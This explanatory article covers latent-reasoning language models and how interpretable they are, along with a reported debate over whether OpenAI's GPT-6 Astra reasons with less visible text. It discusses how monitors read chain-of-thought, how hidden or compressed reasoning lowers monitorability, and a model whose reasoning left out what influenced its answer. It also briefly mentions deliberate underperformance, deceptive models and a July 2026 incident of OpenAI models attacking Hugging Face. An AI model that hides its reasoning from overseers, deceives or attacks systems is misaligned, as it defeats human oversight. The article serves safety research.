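In Hu and Greenblatt's maths test, Gemma had to do all its reasoning in a single forward pass. Latent reasoning models avoid this limit by doing many steps of reasoning in vectors before they write anything, which leaves no transcript of those steps for people to read. Most research has been on two designs. One passes a vector from each position to the next, and the other runs the same layers several times at each position.

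### Feeding the last vector back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Suppose a model has to solve the problem about Maya, who has 3 red marbles and 4 blue ones and gives away 5. An ordinary model might write "3 + 4 = 7". To write the 7, it turns its final vector h into a score for every token and picks "7". The program then looks up the starting vector for "7" and enters it at the next position. Coconut leaves out the choice and the lookup:

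ordinary model: next input = starting vector of the token chosen from softmax(Wh)

Coconut: next input = h

This is possible because the final and starting vectors have the same length. Hao and colleagues call each vector fed back this way a continuous thought. A special token after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to text after a fixed number of thoughts.

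The model learns to use such inputs in stages, starting with fully written solutions. In the next stage, two thoughts replace the first written step, "3 + 4 = 7", and the model learns to predict the remaining text, "7 − 5 = 2" and the answer. Later stages replace more steps until only the answer is left as text. The loss counts only the remaining text, so training favors thoughts that help predict it, whether or not they encode the 7. Anyone who looks for the 7 in a thought's vector is therefore guessing how the model solves the problem.

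### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model called Huginn that has 3.5 billion weights but only eight layers. The first two layers turn the input into a vector e at each position. The middle four form a loop, which starts from a random vector s₀ and combines the current vector with e on every pass:

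s₁ = R(e, s₀), s₂ = R(e, s₁), …, sᵣ = R(e, sᵣ₋₁)

R stands for a matrix that merges the two vectors into one, followed by the four layers. After r passes, the last two layers turn sᵣ into token probabilities. With 32 passes, the input goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The program then draws a token as usual, and the loop at the next position starts from a new random vector. Huginn still writes text, but more passes let it compute for longer before each token.

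*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) calls this design a re-read loop because the model receives the input again on every pass. In a carry loop, the prompt reaches later passes only through the looped vector.

Huginn trained with a random number of passes, averaging about 32, so that it would work with more or fewer. In one failed early run, the model learned to ignore the vector from the previous pass, and it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one.

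### Capacity and use

Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits. Each of the 5,280 numbers in a Huginn vector also takes up 16 bits, so the vector has a nominal capacity of 84,480 bits, 5,280 times that of a token.

This figure treats every possible pattern of bits as a separate message. A network can't use most of them, because later layers may not respond to tiny differences between vectors, and training doesn't reward storing information that doesn't improve predictions. Coconut shows how far the nominal capacity can exceed what a network uses. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, a GPT-2 model trained to write its reasoning produced about 25 tokens per problem, which carry at most about 400 bits. Coconut's six thoughts, with 768 numbers each, had a nominal capacity of 74,000 bits in total at 16 bits per number, yet the model that wrote its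 reasoning solved more problems.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found a similar gap in Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training and feeds back an average of the tokens' starting vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, one token usually dominated this average, and the weights had an entropy of only about 0.26 bits. Replacing the average with the top token's vector left the model's activations almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.996.

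### Where vectors helped and where text stayed ahead

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8k and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. In a ProsQA puzzle, the model might read that Tom is a terpus, that every terpus is a brimpus, and so on, and then have to answer whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 models trained in different ways.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
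|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the training stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Blank tokens in place of thoughts, same stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points and generated 14 tokens instead of 49. But blank tokens in place of the vectors did nearly as well, so most of this gain came from the staged training. On GSM8k the vectors themselves helped, though written reasoning was better. The gains shrank in larger models. With Llama 3 8B, Coconut scored 43.6% on GSM8k, compared with 42.2% for direct answers.

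A later method, CODI, trains one model to reason both in text and in vectors, and to have similar activations just before the answer in both modes. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested CODI on their version of GSM8k, using a Llama model with about a billion weights. CODI scored 56.0%, compared with 59.4% for written reasoning and 35.7% for Coconut.

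These comparisons are between separately trained models, which may have learned different things. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, therefore trained a single CODI model that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning. On GSM8k it scored 36.7% with direct answers, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with latent reasoning. On MultiArith, another set of maths problems, latent reasoning did best, with 83.3% against 80.4% for written reasoning and 67.8% for direct answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained a single model to answer in all three ways, starting from the same base model, but its latent reasoning scored 2.4 points below direct answers and 19.9 points below written reasoning on GSM8k. The two teams used different training data, and the benefit of latent reasoning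 evidently depends a good deal on such details.

Geiping and colleagues report larger gains for Huginn, but these came from combining loops with text. When the prompt included worked examples and Huginn wrote out its steps, its accuracy on GSM8k rose from 0% with one pass to 34.8% with 32 passes. Extra passes helped less on tasks that need less reasoning. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, accuracy was close to its peak after eight passes.

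In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told Huginn to answer GSM8k problems immediately, without writing out steps. It scored 3.1% with four passes through its loop and 4.9% with 32, and did no better with 256. When it wrote out its steps, it scored 24.9%. The loop seems to have made Huginn better at each written step without making those steps unnecessary.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra pass also adds to the time per token, and that standard software uses more memory because it stores a separate set of attention vectors for every pass. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could reuse the storage of earlier passes with little effect on its answers.

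### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues claim that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step can hold only one. In one ProsQA puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories. Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut after one thought, made it continue in text, and recorded the probability of each category it might name. The most likely was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, the most likely was "rorpus", at 0.87, which can be reached from "grimpus" but not from "lempus". They compare this process to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time.

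By itself this is weak evidence, since any model spreads its probability over several words when the next word is uncertain. Later experiments also count against the claim. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all the thoughts from a trained Coconut model, and its accuracy on ProsQA fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. They also trained a model with blank tokens in place of thoughts, and the same search pattern appeared even though the model had no vectors to feed back. When they kept the feedback but shuffled the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed, although accuracy was still 96.0%.

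Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that Coconut instead works out the answer while reading the question, then copies it from thought to thought. In Coconut, the final answer had the highest probability from the start, whereas in a GPT-2 model trained to write its steps, the next category on the path had the highest probability until the last step.

They did find signs of several paths in small models trained from scratch, which had never learned to predict ordinary text. These models gave the correct next category the most probability but also gave wrong ones a substantial share. Without thoughts, the accuracy of a two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. This drop may exaggerate how much the search matters, because training had taught the model to output the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, it may have output a category from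 too early in the path.

Ordinary training may explain the difference. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the language model Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several random tokens. The model's output distribution narrowed sharply in the last layers, but it stayed broad in a copy with random weights. The narrowing developed gradually over training, as one would expect if learning to predict the next token teaches a model to settle on one option.

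### Thoughts that do little

Researchers have found other latent steps that hardly affect the answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, pushed Coconut's thoughts in chosen directions and found that this had much less effect than doing the same to written reasoning. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that models that reason about images gave nearly the same answers when their latent tokens were replaced with random noise. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that latent reasoning in chess also depends more on the model's weights than on its thoughts.

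A model that doesn't need its thoughts may still respond to them. Aswal and colleagues identified the few directions in each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. On ProsQA, removing these directions from Coconut made no difference to accuracy, but amplifying them strongly, by up to 100 times, changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of a thought is a matter of degree. But the result is little evidence of how much the thoughts influence the model at their normal strength.

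### Reading intermediate results

Maths problems are a better test for decoders because the thoughts matter more there. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, accuracy on GSM8k fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. These drops don't prove that the thoughts contained the calculation. The Coconut model with mixed-up training stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without its thoughts, perhaps because its training still included written solutions and it went back to writing its steps.

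Cywinski and colleagues studied CODI on three-step problems. In one, a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to its activations, gave 8 at the third of the six latent vectors and 16 at the fifth. The intermediate values were also prominent in problems the model got wrong.

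To test whether the model used these values, they replaced each of the two vectors with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate value, but it fell notably when they had different values. Replacing the fifth vector sometimes produced the answer that followed from the new value, much more often than replacing it with a random vector did. This is good evidence that the model used the 16, but most answers did not switch, perhaps because the question still contained the original numbers.

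They then blurred those numbers by averaging the question's activations over 50 versions with different numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring its latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well. The vectors therefore seem to have contributed mostly those two values, but the model also relied on what it had computed while processing the question.

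Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions by checking whether all the numbers in a known solution appeared, in a possible order, among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each thought. When they let numbers from the question count as inputs, they found a correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly. Solutions borrowed from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time, even when the researchers tried five for each problem, so chance matches can't explain the result. For problems the models got wrong, the rate was 24% to 36%.

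Their second method does not require knowing the solution. It takes the highest-scoring number at a thought, lists the calculations that could produce it, and tests them by changing the question. If a decoded 30 comes from 10 × 3, changing the 10 to 12 should change the decoded number to 36. For Coconut on GPT-2, this verified a complete solution for 67% of correct answers when three changes all had to work, and for 93% when one was enough. The rates were much lower for wrong answers, and Coconut on Llama did much worse. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this test checks whether the vector tracks the calculation, but not whether the model uses the vector to answer.

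Readable intermediate values may not depend on feeding vectors back into the model. Aswal and colleagues found correct values more often in the model with blank tokens than in CODI. Blank tokens give ordinary layers extra positions at which to calculate, so the values can appear there without feedback.

The same caution applies to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which describes latent vectors as "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". Part of its evidence is that a linear map can recover representations of the written steps from averaged latent vectors. But the steps follow from the question, so the map could succeed even if the vectors held only traces of the question.

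All these models learned from written solutions, which probably makes their vectors easier to read. Cywinski and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that simple lenses may fail on models that learn latent reasoning without written solutions. Longer chains may also be harder to read. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that latent reasoning models encoded intermediate states in tasks with fewer than three steps.

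### Lenses on a loop

Huginn learned from ordinary text and code, without training stages that replaced written steps with vectors. Lu and colleagues read its activations with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first runs the activations through the model's last two layers. The two lenses often gave different results. On an arithmetic problem, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse" after the fourth layer of the loop, while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only one lens at one layer could have concluded that the model wasn't working with numbers.

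They then used the best layer for each lens on 67 short problems that Huginn had solved, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the final answer, 7. Instead, both rose quickly over the first few passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The order briefly reversed around the sixth pass, which Lu and colleagues couldn't explain. They did not change any activations, so the model might still calculate the 6 in a form that neither lens can read.

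*Inside the Loop* (2026) found much clearer steps in small looped models trained on a task where each answer requires following a chain from node to node. In most successful training runs, one more node became readable on each pass. If the chain was longer than the number of passes, the models packed several nodes into a pass. Training on ordinary text may not force a model to follow a sequence as this task does.

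In larger looped language models, extra passes may mostly refine a first guess. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) decoded one model after each of four passes and found that later passes mainly adjusted the probabilities of tokens already ranked near the top after the first. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in many models each layer of the loop settles towards its own fixed vector, so the activations end up repeating the same cycle.

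Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's vectors across passes and found that many settled at one point, while others kept circling or drifted steadily in one direction. The vector for the number 3 in a maths problem, for example, circled. The researchers suggest that the circles might help with arithmetic and that the drift might help the model count passes, but they did not test either idea by changing the vectors.

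Another approach is to design the loop to be easier to read. *J-CoT* (2026) describes a model that passes forward a set of strengths for vocabulary tokens, based on the J-space, instead of a raw vector. People can then inspect what passes between cycles in terms of words, although the model still computes with full vectors within each cycle. Further training could also change what the model uses a token's strength for, so researchers would still need to test the labels.

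### Models that pass vectors to each other

Language models can also exchange vectors, as the game-playing agents of 2017 did. When a transformer reads a text, it stores vectors called keys and values at each layer so that attention can use them at later positions. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) transforms one model's stored vectors and merges them into another's, so the second model receives information without reading any text from the first. The paper reports higher accuracy and efficiency than communication in text, across several tasks and pairs of models.

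*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces LatentMAS, a method that requires no extra training. Each agent reasons by feeding vectors back into its model as input, then passes its working memory to another agent as vectors. The paper reports that these agents are faster, more accurate, and use fewer tokens than agents that communicate in text.

These results show that the receiving model gets something useful, without identifying what it is. *Cache-to-Cache* calls its method "direct semantic communication", and the LatentMAS paper describes its transfer as lossless. A lossless transfer preserves everything in the sender's memory, including any parts that nobody can interpret. To learn what a message contains, researchers could start with the kind of test used on CODI. They would replace the message with one from a problem that differs in a single intermediate result,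 then check whether the receiver's answer changes to match.

Recovering the text behind a message would be easier but, as with text inversion in general, would not show what the sender intends to do. *Reflections on Neuralese* gives an example in which two vectors both translate to "Please write me secure code," although one comes from a model that will write secure code faithfully and the other from a model that will deceive the user.

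## GPT-6 Astra and how much a model can compute without writing

Huginn, Coconut and CODI are research models, but in September 2026 the argument about latent reasoning moved to a product that OpenAI was about to release. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved Astra, the company's new model, would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, an anonymous source told The Information that the technique was recurrent depth, which runs some layers more than once before each token, as Huginn does.

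Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. OpenAI released Astra two days after the report.

### What OpenAI confirmed

Pachocki's reply put a limit on Astra's depth but did not deny that the model uses recurrence. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several OpenAI researchers criticised The Information for causing undue alarm, on the grounds that the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming that Astra has a loop. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later, but did not say how many layers or passes it uses. On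 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

OpenAI also insisted that Astra is not a "neuralese" model. That depends on the definition, since under the narrow one any loop that returns activations to an earlier layer would count as neuralese. The important disagreement is over how much reasoning Astra can do between tokens.

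### Serial depth

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. For a transformer, it is simplest to count layers. If a model has n layers and runs k of them r times, then

depth of one pass = n + (r − 1) × k

An ordinary model with 100 layers has a depth of 100. If it ran 50 of those layers three times, its depth would be 100 + 2 × 50 = 200. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work on at once but does not increase its depth.

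A problem that requires 20,000 consecutive layer steps takes the ordinary model at least 200 passes, and it has to write a token after each one to carry its progress forward. The looped model needs only 100 passes. If a problem requires 150 steps, the ordinary model has to write something before it can answer, while the looped model can answer in a single pass without writing down any of its working.

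Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, argue that the most dangerous actions would require sophisticated planning, which would in turn require written text as working memory. Depth matters for safety because a deeper forward pass lets a model plan further before it needs that memory.

Pachocki's figure is reassuring in that a model twice as deep as GPT-4 still has to write a great deal to solve a hard problem. But it compares Astra with a model from 2023, not with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show how much changed between Sol and Astra. No one outside OpenAI can convert the figure into a number of layers either, because the company's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture.

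Depth also sets only an upper limit on how much a model can compute without writing. Some small looped models learned to follow several links of a chain in one pass, and better training could similarly let a model do more with the same number of layers. Finding out how much Astra can do without writing requires testing it.

### Half an hour of maths in one pass

The usual measure is the time horizon without written reasoning. Researchers record how long skilled people take to solve each problem, make the model answer immediately, and find the human solving time at which the model gets half the problems right.

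The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used competition maths to measure how much models can compute without writing, before Astra's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training, since it could recall those answers without reasoning.

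An outside study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used 37 sets of tasks, 31 of which required a short answer. The table shows some of the scores.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
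| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

According to the study, Astra did much better on tasks that require serial reasoning, as one would expect from a deeper model. But it improved by only 6 points on sudoku, which also seems to require serial reasoning.

Turning such scores into a single time horizon proved difficult, because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets. The study fits a curve for the probability p of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes:

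p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

Here h is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and a determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. On the short-answer tasks, the best fit had h at 2.5 hours and a at only 0.28. A curve this flat gives little information about the problem length at which success drops to half, especially when the collection has few long problems.

The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This raised a to 0.55 and lowered h to 18.7 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data supported this assumption. The reply was that a model that does badly at some short puzzles would surely fail at some very long ones, and that adding even one imaginary 32-hour set lowers the median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6 hours. The study's final estimate is 8 minutes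 to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. It estimates GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a very wide margin of error.

The assumption matters much less when the required reliability is higher. The length of problem that Astra solves 80% of the time is 1 minute without the imaginary sets and 1.5 minutes with them. Astra can therefore solve some surprisingly long problems without writing, as the "half an hour" figure suggests, but it still fails on one in five that take a person a minute or two.

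Human minutes do not measure the model's steps, either. A person may spend most of half an hour looking for a method that the model recognises immediately. This is one way the horizon could grow more than eightfold without a similar increase in depth. Commenters on the study disagreed about the danger. One thought that even four minutes would be long enough for a person to decide to misbehave and choose a first step. Another replied that up to an hour is not enough for real long-term planning if developers are competent, but called the trend extremely concerning.

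Astra can also benefit from extra positions without extra depth. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its score on competition maths rose by another 12.4 percentage points. The model did not write these numbers, so they could not contain its intermediate results and must have helped in the same way as the blank tokens in the Coconut experiments.

### How much the written reasoning reveals

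Written reasoning has been a useful though incomplete record of what a model computes. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested whether a language model acting as a monitor could catch agents secretly carrying out a side task. Reading GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitor's detection rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller, perhaps because the monitor saw only summaries of its reasoning, or because the monitor usually caught the model without it.

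A model's reasoning can also reveal intentions that its actions don't. If a model does badly on a test, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or deliberately held back. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face.

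OpenAI used tests that *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) introduced to measure how much Astra's reasoning reveals. Astra performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the addition influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took, or say whether Astra cheated on a coding task.

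The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags a random half of cases scores 0.25.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's at most lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost all the tests. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer and largely closed in three of the tests.

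This is partly expected of a model that needs to write less, and it supports Pachocki's view that harder work still leaves a trace. But in two tests the gap remained even when both models wrote at length. In one of them, about a patient's opinion, the added material changed Astra's answers, while its reasoning made an apparently independent case for them. Longer reasoning doesn't help a monitor if it omits the influence.

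A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement is real, since Astra's final answers in the patient test mentioned the added material more often than Sol's did. Other parts are not real, and one apparent gain came mostly from two cases the monitor had missed with Sol. When the monitor could see everything, Astra still scored lower than Sol at most lengths. Tests that asked the models to evade monitoring also showed a decline.

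AISI read Astra's raw reasoning and could generally understand it, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in later turns of a long task.

### Better prediction and less writing

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the release, describes OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning as "progressively diminishing". It gives three causes, none of them architectural: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

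In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes more systematically. The researchers used two proxies for monitorability, which were what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, called controllability. They found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improved what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training data written by models could increase controllability.

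Perplexity is e raised to the power of the training loss, so developers have always tried to lower it. Lowering it reduces a model's need to write out its working, plausibly because people leave out most of theirs. A textbook may give the result of a calculation straight after the question, and a model can predict that result only if it has memorized it or computes it in the same forward pass.

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. The first is easy to misread because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and the text may be just as informative as before. Even so, OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

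The finding about architecture supports Astra's critics more than Pachocki's first statements did, though it doesn't show how much of Astra's ability came from a loop. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater controllability, but that claim does not cover what Astra can do without writing. Separating the two causes properly would require training the same model with and without the loop.

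draganover approaches the question from outside by comparing perplexity with ability across many models. The post finds that lower perplexity consistently goes with more ability to work without writing, and argues that looping can add to this. The relationship doesn't prove that perplexity is the cause, since models with lower perplexity are often larger and deeper as well.

According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which made the model look typical. When draganover left Astra out of the fit, the model scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark. Better perplexity alone would not explain such a jump. Possible explanations include a loop, better training data, and problems that the model had already seen.

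Barlark also puts the later GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 standard deviations above the line on a different benchmark, which suggests that the jump was not unique to the first Astra. The figure doesn't show that the newer model can do more without writing, because the size of a standard deviation here depends on how widely earlier models were scattered on each benchmark.

### Whether to allow more depth

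Many critics worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Kahn reports that they expected other companies to adopt recurrent depth and take it further, until nobody could read how the models reason. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made this point in reply to Pachocki. Hashim describes the view that any step towards hidden reasoning is "crossing the Rubicon", because companies can keep a rule against giving up legibility for performance only if none of them makes an exception. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, also called it a red line. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, add a concern about accountability, arguing that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

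If twice the depth of GPT-4 is acceptable, a competitor can argue that three times is too. This argument from precedent doesn't depend on Astra being dangerous, so Pachocki's figure doesn't refute it. The argument is weaker on what limit to set. A ban on loops would be easy to state, but a company could still stack more ordinary layers, and improvements in perplexity would continue to reduce the need to write. A limit on what a model can do without writing would cover all of these, but it would rely on tests that are already running out of hard enough problems.

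The argument for modest depth is that it keeps most of the benefit of written reasoning while making models cheaper to run. The results at longer lengths give this some support. But the November study implies that monitorability would change even if depth stayed constant. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

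If so, developers will have to read activations whatever they decide about loops. Pachocki sees "great value" in combining the two kinds of monitoring, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from Astra's results that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the written reasoning. Current decoders are a poor substitute for written reasoning because natural language autoencoders often produce false details. Decoders also depend on the text they would replace. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to establish which statements were lies, and Bauer and colleagues used it to write training questions for their oracle. If models stop writing their reasoning down, researchers will lose one of the few sources of answers for checking decoders.

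Further training may make a model's written reasoning more informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output, without using a monitor or labels. The extra training improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less revealing for different reasons. But a model could also earn the reward by settling on an answer silently and then writing reasoning that predicts it perfectly. That reasoning would help a monitor anticipate what the model does, though it might not show why.

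### What outsiders cannot check

Independent researchers can't examine Astra's layers or apply a lens or probe to its activations, as they can with Huginn. They can't properly switch off its reasoning either, because OpenAI has no plans to offer that setting. The outside estimate of Astra's time horizon therefore used the lowest effort setting and a prompt telling the model to answer from immediate recall. The model used no reasoning tokens in these runs, but for earlier models the researchers had used a different prompt and taken eight samples per question instead of one.

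Even official testers had limited time and access. AISI had too little time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it makes no claim about how monitorable the model is overall. When it ran long simulated cyber tasks through the public interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. Apollo Research, another tester, compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

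Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report the monitorability of their models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that under the EU's code of practice, developers do this through a filing to the European AI Office. A regulator could use the filing to ask how many times Astra runs its layers, but independent researchers still could not repeat the tests without access to the model.
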